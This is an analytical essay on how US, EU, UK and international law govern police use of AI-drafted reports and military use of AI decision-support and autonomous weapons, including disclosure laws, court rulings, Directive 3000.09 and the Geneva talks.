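Forces can also audit a sample of finished reports. Police in Boulder, Colorado, tried comparing AI-assisted reports with the video every month, and Oklahoma City police tried comparing them with reports written by officers. In the example above, a random sample of 300 signed reports would contain about six faulty ones, from which the force could estimate that its error rate was between about 1% and 4%. That estimate would help the force decide whether to keep the tool, but it wouldn't help the people named in the other 194 faulty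 reports. An audit of air strikes would likewise come too late for anyone killed by mistake.

When a decision is serious enough, it may be right to repeat the work. A second analyst could read the original intelligence and reach a conclusion before seeing the model's. The agency would save little or no time on those cases, and would have to save it on work where a missed error does less harm.

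## What law binds police who use general-purpose AI?

Officers will sign some reports that contain AI errors, and the people named in those reports will depend on the law to expose them. American police answer mainly to rules of criminal procedure that courts developed decades before language models existed. The European Union has a detailed AI law, but its main duties for police cover only listed uses and don't apply until December 2027. The United Kingdom relies on general duties about equality, privacy and data.

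To see how the American rules work, suppose police arrest a man after a fight outside a bar. On the body-camera audio, a bystander says the man "threw a punch". The drafting software writes that he "threw the first punch", and the officer signs the report without noticing the change. The report now makes the man look like the aggressor, which weakens his claim of self-defence.

### Probable cause

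After an arrest without a warrant, a judge must promptly decide whether police had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person committed a crime. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) and later fixed the normal limit at 48 hours. The judge can rely on the officer's written statement alone. The arrested person has no constitutional right to question the officer at this stage, so the defence learns only what the statement contains.

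The man also has little remedy if the officer made an honest mistake. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant who challenges a false statement in a warrant application must show that the officer lied or recklessly disregarded the truth. Carelessness isn't enough, and missing one wrong word in a fluent draft looks like carelessness. A lawyer would have a better argument for recklessness if the officer had signed dozens of drafts without changing anything.

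Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, has been less willing to trust AI-assisted statements. In the first of two cases reported in November 2026, a state trooper had arrested a driver for allegedly driving at more than 100 mph and showing signs of intoxication. According to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* (2026), the trooper's statement ended with a notice that Truleo's AI had helped to generate it and that every fact came from the officer's account, but the paperwork didn't include that account. Fenzel wrote that he couldn't tell which allegations the AI had written and that he was "unable to determine probable cause at this time". He released the driver, but prosecutors later charged the man.

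In the second case, from the town of Gilbert, police arrested a woman after a domestic disturbance and used Draft One to draft the report. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, aggravated assault. ABC15's account of the order shows that this was because the narrative said there were no specific threats and the woman hadn't moved towards the alleged victim, not because of the AI. He found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because the police had said so little about what the AI contributed.

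AI was therefore the deciding issue only in the first decision, and neither decision binds another judge. Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised the issue. Still, Fenzel's objection is reasonable, and police could easily meet it by attaching the officer's own notes or the transcript.

The county attorney's office tried a different solution. Two days before the Gilbert arrest, it sent police agencies a model disclosure in which the officer declares that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" and did not independently establish facts. That could be true of software that tidies up an officer's notes, but an officer who used Draft One would be unwise to sign it, because Draft One selects which parts of a recording to put in the narrative. The orders also give departments a reason not to disclose AI use where disclosure is optional, since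 in both cases the officer's disclosure prompted the commissioner's doubts.

### Charging

A prosecutor next decides whether to charge the man, often after reading little more than the report. Professional rules bar prosecutors from pursuing a charge they know lacks probable cause, but no general rule requires them to ask how an officer wrote the report. The defence learns the charge, but usually not why the prosecutor chose it.

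Prosecutors can also refuse AI-drafted reports. In September 2024 the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told local police that it would not accept any narrative produced with AI assistance. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) describes the office as the first in the country to publicly announce such a policy.

In the office's memo, which GeekWire published in full, senior prosecutor Daniel Clark cited an "otherwise excellent" report that mentioned an officer who had never been at the scene. He feared that an officer would swear to a report like that, be proved wrong in court and blame the AI, with no saved draft to support the explanation. He also objected that Draft One didn't track its own error rate, and that public chatbots such as ChatGPT didn't meet the security rules for criminal-justice data. Axon replied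 that it had tuned the model to minimise speculation and that officers remained responsible for their reports.

Connecticut's prosecutors have imposed a similar moratorium, according to Police1. These refusals can work faster than legislation, because a police department gains little from a report that its prosecutor won't accept. But they work only if the prosecutor knows that AI was involved. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) describes a Seattle sergeant who used ChatGPT and other AI tools to help write internal reports. The police watchdog looked into it only because someone complained.

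### Disclosure to the defence

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must give the defence evidence that favours the accused and might change the result. Later cases extended the duty to evidence that undermines a witness's credibility and evidence that only the police hold. If an AI's first draft of a police report said that the other man in a fight swung first, and the officer deleted that sentence, the draft could fall under *Brady*.

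The rule helps little if nobody kept the draft. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that losing evidence that might have helped the defence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. A department that buys software that never saves drafts can probably say it was following the product's normal design. The man in the example would still have the recording, if the department kept it, but not the draft showing where the extra word came from.

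California's SB 524, in force since January 1, 2026, is the first state law to deal with this directly. The text published by CalMatters (2025) tells every law enforcement agency to have a policy under which an AI-assisted report must:

- name each AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part";
- carry the officer's signature, verifying that the officer reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.

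The agency must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It needs an audit trail showing who used the AI and which recordings went into it. The software supplier may not sell or share the data but may use it to fix problems, reduce bias and improve the system.

An earlier version of the bill would have required agencies to keep every draft. The final version requires them to keep only the first, defined as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". If an officer adds a note and generates the narrative again, the agency doesn't have to keep the second draft. The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement. That seems fair to officers, since they didn't write it, but it will make it harder for a defence lawyer to present a discarded sentence as something the officer said.

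SB 524's definition of AI leaves a larger gap. It covers systems that write a narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictated report. Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524*, a law firm's guide, notes that the law doesn't apply to every use of AI. It may not cover an officer who types a few notes into ChatGPT and pastes the answer into a report, or one who uses Draft One with typed notes and no recording, which Axon now allows.

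The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since May 2025, is broader but requires much less record-keeping. It covers any police report or other law enforcement record created with the help of generative AI, so it would cover the typed notes. The record must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they read and reviewed it for accuracy. Agencies must tell staff which AI tools they may use and for what tasks. The law doesn't require agencies to keep a draft, log the recordings or name the program in the report. FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) records that a second bill, which would have made agencies publish their AI policies, passed Utah's Senate 28–0 but never became law.

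A defendant in Utah can therefore learn that AI helped write the report, while one in California can also compare the first draft with the final version. When California passed its law, the EFF pointed out that Draft One was designed not to keep a record of who wrote what, so either Axon would have to change the product or officers would have to save the drafts themselves. Neither state's law specifies what happens to a prosecution if police don't comply, though Utah's mentions workplace discipline. California's sets no penalty.

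### Cross-examination

If the case goes to trial, the prosecution generally can't read the report to the jury instead of calling the officer. The Sixth Amendment gives the defendant a right to confront the witnesses against him, and federal rules of evidence bar prosecutors from substituting police observations in an official report for testimony. The report still matters, because the officer will probably reread it before testifying and the defence can use it to show inconsistencies.

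The defence can learn the most here. A lawyer can play the audio and ask where the word "first" came from and how long the officer spent checking the draft. A saved draft may also help the officer by showing that the software introduced the error, though it won't explain why the officer signed it. According to Police1, Eric Atstupenas, the Massachusetts police lawyer, told chiefs at a conference that this matters most in use-of-force cases, because they depend on what the officer perceived and the language model was not there.

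The best-known judicial criticism of AI in such a report comes from a civil case, *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2025). Protesters and journalists had sued over federal immigration agents' use of tear gas and other force in the Chicago area. In a footnote, Judge Sara Ellis described a body-camera video in which an agent gave ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, and asked it to compile a narrative for a report. She wrote that, to the extent that agents used ChatGPT to write their reports, the practice further undermined their credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

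The footnote was a small part of a long opinion. Ellis had already found the government's evidence not credible because the videos contradicted it. In one report an agent described protesters as "becoming increasingly hostile", but the footage showed them just standing there when agents first used force. ChatGPT may not have caused any of these discrepancies, since people can write misleading reports without it. Ellis knew about the AI only because the agent's camera happened to be recording.

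In March 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit vacated Ellis's injunction, finding that the case appeared to be moot after the operation ended and that the order was far too broad. The court also called the injunction's factual basis open to debate. Because the plaintiffs had dropped the case, no appeals court had decided whether Ellis was entitled to disbelieve all the government's witnesses. Lawyers can still quote her footnote, but other courts don't have to follow it.

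### Plea

Most defendants never get to cross-examine a witness. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson writes in FlaglerLive that more than 95% of cases rely on plea bargaining. In many minor cases, he adds, the police report is also the basis for pretrial detention, sentencing and decisions to revoke probation.

A guilty plea must be voluntary and informed, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that the Constitution doesn't require prosecutors to disclose, before a plea, evidence that only undermines a witness's credibility. An early draft that casts doubt on the officer's care could easily count as such evidence. Some states require earlier disclosure, but even there, a public defender with a hundred open cases may not have time to listen to the recording, and a defendant who can go home today by pleading guilty may not want to wait.

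California's public defenders supported SB 524 partly for this reason. Kate Chatfield, who heads their association, said in a State Senate press release that too often "police narratives become the default truth". The label and the saved draft will help most if defence lawyers receive them before the plea offer expires, which SB 524 doesn't guarantee.

### The European Union's list of uses

The bans in the EU's AI Act have applied since February 2025. Police may not use AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime, and nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, added two bans to the original eight, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, but these target sexual deepfakes and child abuse material and have little to do with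 police work.

The ban on live facial recognition in public places has three exceptions: finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it first. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

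The word "solely" makes the ban on crime prediction quite narrow. It doesn't cover software that supports a person's assessment when that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Such software is likely to be high-risk instead. Annex III of the Act lists five high-risk uses in law enforcement:

- assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime;
- lie detectors and similar tools;
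- evaluating the reliability of evidence;
- assessing someone's risk of offending or reoffending, if not solely by profiling, or assessing their personality or past criminal behaviour;
- profiling people during an investigation or prosecution.

Before a police force first uses a high-risk system, it must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how the force will use the system and how often, whom it may harm, how people will supervise it and what the force will do if something goes wrong. The force then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Someone seriously affected by a decision that relied on the system can generally ask for an explanation of the system's role, although other laws can restrict this.

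The public won't see much of this, because police systems are registered in a secure section of an EU database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open. Most other high-risk systems are registered in the public part. *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, criticises the secrecy and traces some of it to police lobbying. An internal document that Statewatch obtained credits a group of senior officers with several changes in EU governments' position, including exceptions from publishing which AI systems police use. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a suspect could exploit detailed knowledge of a surveillance tool, but that doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know that a force uses software to assess whether witnesses are reliable.

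These duties were supposed to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and systems already on the market have longer to comply. The deadline for older systems meant for public authorities is August 2, 2030, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy). A police force that installs a system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore use it for almost three years before the high-risk rules apply.

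### How a chatbot can fall outside the list

A detective in Lyon might ask a chatbot to summarise 400 witness statements, suggest what to investigate next and draft an application to search a flat. If the chatbot doesn't assess a person or judge whether evidence is reliable, none of the five uses clearly covers this work. Yet a summary that omits an alibi could do as much harm as a mistaken risk score.

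The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Police therefore can't take a system off the high-risk list by having an officer make the final decision. The detective's summary is still not covered, because that use isn't on the list.

Suppliers can also argue that a listed system isn't high-risk because it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. They make that assessment themselves, which Statewatch considers a serious weakness. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

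Other European law still applies to the detective. The 2016 Law Enforcement Directive governs how police handle personal data and restricts decisions made solely by machines, and a 2012 directive gives suspects access to the evidence against them. But the AI Act doesn't require the police to label the search application as AI-written, because the Act's labelling duty for users covers only text published to inform the public.

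### The United Kingdom after *Bridges*

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The leading case, *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), concerned live facial recognition, a narrow tool, but part of its reasoning applies to any software that police buy. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force after it used facial recognition cameras near him on a Cardiff shopping street and at a protest.

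The Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully in three ways. Its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with the right to privacy was not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The force's data protection assessment was deficient because it wrongly assumed that the force had complied with that right. The force had also breached the equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions might affect different groups, including people of different races and sexes.

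The court found that the force had never done enough to check whether the software was biased, though it didn't find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the court found understandable, but it held that this didn't relieve the force of its own duty. The court also considered the two uses of the cameras proportionate, so Bridges lost on that point and the judgment didn't ban the technology.

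The equality ruling is the most useful part for general-purpose AI because the duty applies to every police function, whether or not anyone has listed it as high-risk. A force that buys a drafting tool can't simply rely on the supplier's assurance that the tool treats people equally. Testing it with different names and dialects would help to meet the duty. It's much less clear how many uses of an open-ended chatbot a force must test. The privacy ruling may help less, because courts demand more precise rules for more intrusive powers, and drafting a report from a recording that police already hold is less intrusive than scanning a crowd.

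National guidance adds some detail but has little force. In 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council adopted its Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing, which commits forces to AI that is lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. The covenant sets no penalty for breaking these commitments, and two years later West Midlands Police still relied on Copilot output about a football match that never took place.

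In January 2026 the British government announced Police.AI, a national centre to help police forces test and adopt AI, with more than £115 million over three years. The government has also promised a public register of the AI tools that forces use, which would give the public more information than the EU's closed database does. But the centre's purpose is to spread AI through policing, so it is poorly placed to tell a force to stop using it.

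The main recent legislation, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, has since February 2026 given police more freedom to make significant decisions about people solely by machine, except where the decision relies on sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. The person affected is normally entitled to be told, to object and to have a human reconsider. These safeguards don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the original decision, so they probably don't cover a signed AI-drafted statement. A court would have to decide whether signing after a quick skim counts as meaningful involvement.

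English disclosure rules already cover drafts of witness statements. The code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires investigators to keep any draft whose content differs from the final version. That should include drafts produced by ADA, Hertfordshire's statement-drafting tool, even though the code can't have been written with language models in mind.

### What the three systems leave uncovered

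The man arrested outside the bar would have different protections in each place.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the report say that AI drafted it? | In California and Utah; elsewhere it mostly depends on local policy | Not under the AI Act | No specific law |
| Must police keep the AI's draft? | The first draft, in California | Not under the AI Act, if the tool only drafts reports | Drafts of witness statements that differ from the final one, in England and Wales |
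| Must police consider bias before use? | No national rule | For high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Yes, for any use |
| Can the public see which tools police use? | Depends on the state and city | Not in the EU database, for high-risk police systems | The government has promised a register |

California requires the clearest label, and British police have the broadest duty to look for bias. EU law would protect him the most if the software assessed his likelihood of reoffending, but very little if it only wrote the report.

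All three systems offer weak remedies when police break the rules. A British judge can exclude evidence that would make a trial unfair, and American courts can exclude some evidence that police obtained unconstitutionally, but a missing label or a lost draft does not automatically lead to exclusion in either country. The AI Act lets each member state decide whether its own public authorities can be fined. Three years after the cameras first scanned the Cardiff street, *Bridges* ended with a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully.

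These laws are even weaker on AI use early in an investigation. If a chatbot suggests a suspect and a detective then finds ordinary evidence against him, the final report can be truthful while describing only that evidence. SB 524 wouldn't apply, because the AI didn't draft the report. European law would treat the suggestion as high-risk if it involved profiling, and Britain's equality duty would apply in principle. To rely on either, though, the suspect would first have to find out that a chatbot had named him.

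## What law binds armed forces that use general-purpose AI?

International humanitarian law concentrates on what attackers must do before they fire, because no court can undo a mistaken air strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes respect for the Geneva Conventions, explains in its *Frequently asked questions* that these duties apply whatever software the attackers use. The newer rules written with AI in mind are narrower. Most cover weapons that choose their own targets, but not software that helps a person choose them.

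### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Suppose an armed force is considering a strike on a warehouse. An analyst gives a language model 600 intercepted messages, drone reports and database entries, and the model writes a one-page summary concluding that a militia stores rockets there. The summary leaves out a drone report from the previous week showing that displaced families have moved in next door.

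The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A warehouse becomes a military objective if the militia's use of it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If the rockets are there, the strike passes this test. If the model misread a message about machine parts, the force may be about to bomb a civilian building.

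Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander who doesn't know about the families can't weigh the harm to them. Courts judge commanders on what they could have expected at the time, not on what happened. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, a UN tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". The drone report was in the files, so it was available. Courts have yet to decide whether reading only an AI summary counts as reasonable use.

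The duty to take precautions is the most demanding of the three for general-purpose AI. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. They must also choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* identifies Article 57 as one of the few provisions that clearly imply a human decision-maker. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

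"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. Planners with a day to spare could open the model's sources and check their dates, but planners under fire might have to act on the summary. The feasibility standard could also support using AI, because a model that reads 600 documents in a minute may find a drone report that a tired analyst would have missed. If testing showed that such a tool was reliably better than the staff, a commander who refused to use it might be neglecting a feasible precaution.

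In the first days of the Iran war, US forces hit a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The attack killed 175 people, most of them young girls. Some commentators speculated that Claude was involved, but the technology scholar Kevin Baker, quoted in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), blamed an old entry in the targeting system Maven and the officials behind it. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. A language model that summarised the same entry would probably have repeated the mistake, so the duty to verify has to include checking how old the records are.

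### Is the software a means or method of warfare?

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, describes this weapon review as having a gatekeeping role, since it can keep a weapon off the battlefield or attach conditions to its use.

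Most states don't seem to conduct Article 36 reviews. More than 170 have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The United States and Israel, which are outside the protocol, do conduct them. The United States says it does so as a matter of policy and that Article 36 doesn't reflect customary law, the unwritten law that binds states without a treaty.

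The ICRC derives a separate duty to review weapons from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges every party to "respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. Buchan agrees that Article 1 requires a review before a weapon enters service. However, he considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36, which starts when a state is still studying the weapon and covers all the international law that binds the state.

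The protocol doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method", so a state can decide that software which only summarises intelligence is none of these. Many states that review weapons would probably take that view of the warehouse model. Buchan distinguishes decision-support systems from decision-making systems, which can act without further human input.

The argument for reviewing the model is that it helps determine who gets attacked. Justin McClelland, a British military lawyer, argued in 2003 that "means of warfare" includes equipment that isn't a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Software that turns raw intelligence into targets fits that description well. The software might also count as part of a method of warfare. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapon reviews extends them to how a force will use a weapon under its tactics and operating procedures, and striking on the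 basis of AI summaries is arguably a new procedure. Some governments have accepted a weaker form of the idea. In a non-binding 2023 declaration promoted by the United States, they undertook to take steps "such as legal reviews" to keep military AI lawful, and the declaration's definition of military AI includes decision-support systems.

Opponents can point to the ordinary meaning of "means of warfare". A 2009 expert manual on air and missile warfare, produced at Harvard, limits the term to weapons, weapon systems and platforms used for attack. A summary injures nobody until a person acts on it, and Article 57 already governs that person. A broader reading would also be hard to limit, since commanders have long used maps, satellite photographs and spreadsheets to choose targets. If every tool that informs a strike needs a review, the Pentagon might have to review every agent its staff have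 built on GenAI.mil.

Another practical objection is that reviewers ask whether a weapon would be unlawful in its intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and its supplier may replace it next month. Buchan adds that reviewers need a good grasp of the technology and may have to consult its developers, who can't always explain why a system built on neural networks behaves as it does. A battlefield commander may lack that expertise, even with a legal adviser.

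These objections are convincing against a review of the model in general, but much weaker against a review of a particular use, such as preparing target files, with set instructions, sources and limits. Such a review would leave out the travel forms and cover the warehouse summary, and a change of model could trigger a new one. It also suits Buchan's view that reviews should help commanders learn how to use complex technology lawfully. The ICRC is concerned about human over-reliance on decision-support systems as well as the systems' unreliability. Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, propose constraints on both the design and the use of these systems, which a review could impose before the first strike.

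### Directive 3000.09

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to the whole department and covers weapons from design to use. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. For example, a missile that an operator sends against a particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous, but a missile that may attack any tank of a certain model it finds is autonomous.

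Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define the phrase. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but the directive doesn't require this. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, lists the supposed requirement among the myths he tries to correct in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Under the directive, an operator can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what to activate a weapon, and then let it select the individual target.

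The main safeguard is a senior review. Before formal development, an autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The reviewers check, among other things, that:

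- the weapon will finish its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator;
- realistic tests have covered an enemy's likely countermeasures;
- operators have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the targets can require a new review. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking incoming missiles or other objects rather than people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises the law Congress passed on notification of such waivers.

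The directive excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and any system that isn't a weapon, so it doesn't cover a stand-alone model that writes target summaries. If the model were built into a weapon that finds, identifies and suggests targets, the directive would class that weapon as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the targets. The weapon would need testing and a legal review but still wouldn't need senior approval. An operator who accepts 50 suggestions in an hour has selected 50 targets under this definition, even though the evidence on automation bias gives reason to doubt how much judgement went into each one.

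CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the definition should explicitly cover the software that directs drones and missiles, because the decision to strike is increasingly made there. This would close a gap for agents that can order an attack. It wouldn't clearly cover the warehouse model, because the proposed definition still requires a system to select and engage targets without human intervention, and that model can't attack anything without a person.

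### The order to rewrite it

On May 19, 2026, Senator Joni Ernst asked Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whether the rules were keeping pace with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that develops and fields uncrewed systems. The group's budget was due to rise from $225 million to about $55 billion in a year. Michael replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief. He cited what adversaries could now do and the lessons of the Iran war, and predicted that the policy would change more often in future. Michael is one of the officials who must approve a new autonomous weapon before development begins.

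In a national security memorandum on June 5, President Trump ordered the update and told the department to adopt AI faster. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum allowed 90 days for the revision and required yearly reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by withdrawing access to their bases. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried, because he trusts the armed forces to want weapons that work reliably.

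The deadline passed on September 3. The department's directives website still has the January 2023 version, so if officials have finished a revision, they have not posted it there.

### The defence bill in Congress

A directive binds the department only until the department changes it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. Its requirements for the systems are more detailed than the directive's. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, receive adequate monitoring data, and intervene or shut it down. A fail-safe would have to let them take manual control, and the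 system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets.

The record-keeping rule would be valuable for general-purpose AI but difficult to apply. A force can save the warehouse model's instructions, sources and answer. Recording its logic is harder, because a language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. A sensible rule would require forces to keep the inputs and the exact model version, so that investigators could rerun the request with the drone report removed or moved to the top.

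The draft would also bar the armed forces from letting AI or autonomous systems decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It doesn't include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. It is less clear whether a model could advise the person who decides on a launch. That is a serious omission, because models readily chose nuclear options in some crisis simulations.

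The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 and also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. It assigned the Pentagon's test office to check that systems work against realistic adversaries. That same year, the Pentagon asked for a two-thirds cut in the office's budget.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft has a broader scope but fewer fixed requirements, and it would leave the Pentagon to write the rules itself. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the draft would direct the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. This explicitly includes operational planning, target development and recommendations to attack, so it would almost certainly cover the warehouse summary. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute,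 a Washington think tank, calls it a "big change". The Senate draft would also cover some of this software. NOTUS reports that it would forbid the armed forces to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgement, though it doesn't explain what that judgement would involve.

The two drafts would work better combined, with the House version setting what the rules cover and the Senate version setting what they require. Congress still had no final bill in early December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes continuing doubts about a related plan for an autonomous warfare command. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January. If the current Congress doesn't pass the NDAA by then, the bill lapses and the new Congress must start again. That might help the AI provisions, since Democrats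 wrote most of them, but Trump could veto the result.

### Europe's exclusion and the voluntary agreements

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts systems with an exclusively military, defence or national security purpose, and the exemption covers private contractors as well as governments. The Act's preamble justifies this partly on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework for defence. In practice, that means the rules on attack and weapon reviews described above, which bind every EU member because all have joined Additional Protocol I.

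The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it can end when the purpose changes. If an army lends its surveillance software to police for use at a protest, the Act applies to the police use. A company that sells one general-purpose model to hospitals and armies still has a supplier's duties for that model, although the army's targeting system remains exempt.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in general, covering decision support as well as weapons. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of these systems and asked the secretary-general to collect states' views. General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding.

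The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started, have a similarly broad scope and have lost support from major powers. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. Computer Sweden's *Toppmöte om militär AI gav vaga resultat* notes that the statement wasn't legally binding, that Israel attended without signing and that the organisers hadn't invited Russia. China declined to endorse the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and the United States and China did not.

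### The Geneva conference

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. On September 5, 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, they agreed on a non-binding text that could serve as a basis for rules. The United States sought flexibility on human judgement, and campaigners complained that states had weakened the text in the final hours, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

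The next step was a review conference in Geneva that began on November 16. A month earlier, 163 states had voted at the General Assembly for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*.

| Country or group | Position on new rules |
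|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a protocol that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts others |
| About 100 states in all | Binding rules within a short time |
| United States | Five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument |
| Russia | National guidelines |
| Israel | Against binding rules |
| France | A mixture of binding and non-binding provisions |
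| China | Abstained in October, but reportedly open to a new protocol |

News reports conflict on whether France and Germany wanted binding rules. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* summarises a Guardian report that listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. The American broadcaster NPR reported that France and Germany were among at least 50 countries seeking a strict timetable for binding rules. France's mixed proposal, described in Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, may explain part of the confusion.

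The case for binding law rests partly on urgency. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other campaign groups, warned that autonomous weapons could become entrenched in military practice before binding law is in place, and called for a protocol within a year. The ICRC wants to ban weapons that autonomously target people and weapons whose effects users can't predict. A fighter can surrender in a second with a gesture that a machine may not recognise. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* explains that the ICRC would limit the targets, area and duration of use of other autonomous weapons, and require an effective way to switch them off.

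The United States argues that international humanitarian law is already sufficient. In its November 4 working paper, it added that governments can update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, that a treaty would put members and non-members under different rules, and that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. The last claim may well be true of some weapons, but Banner and Backbone found no test data supporting it in the coverage. Governments can also loosen non-binding rules quickly. Directive 3000.09 already requires limits on time and area much like those the ICRC wants, and Trump gave officials 90 days to rewrite it.

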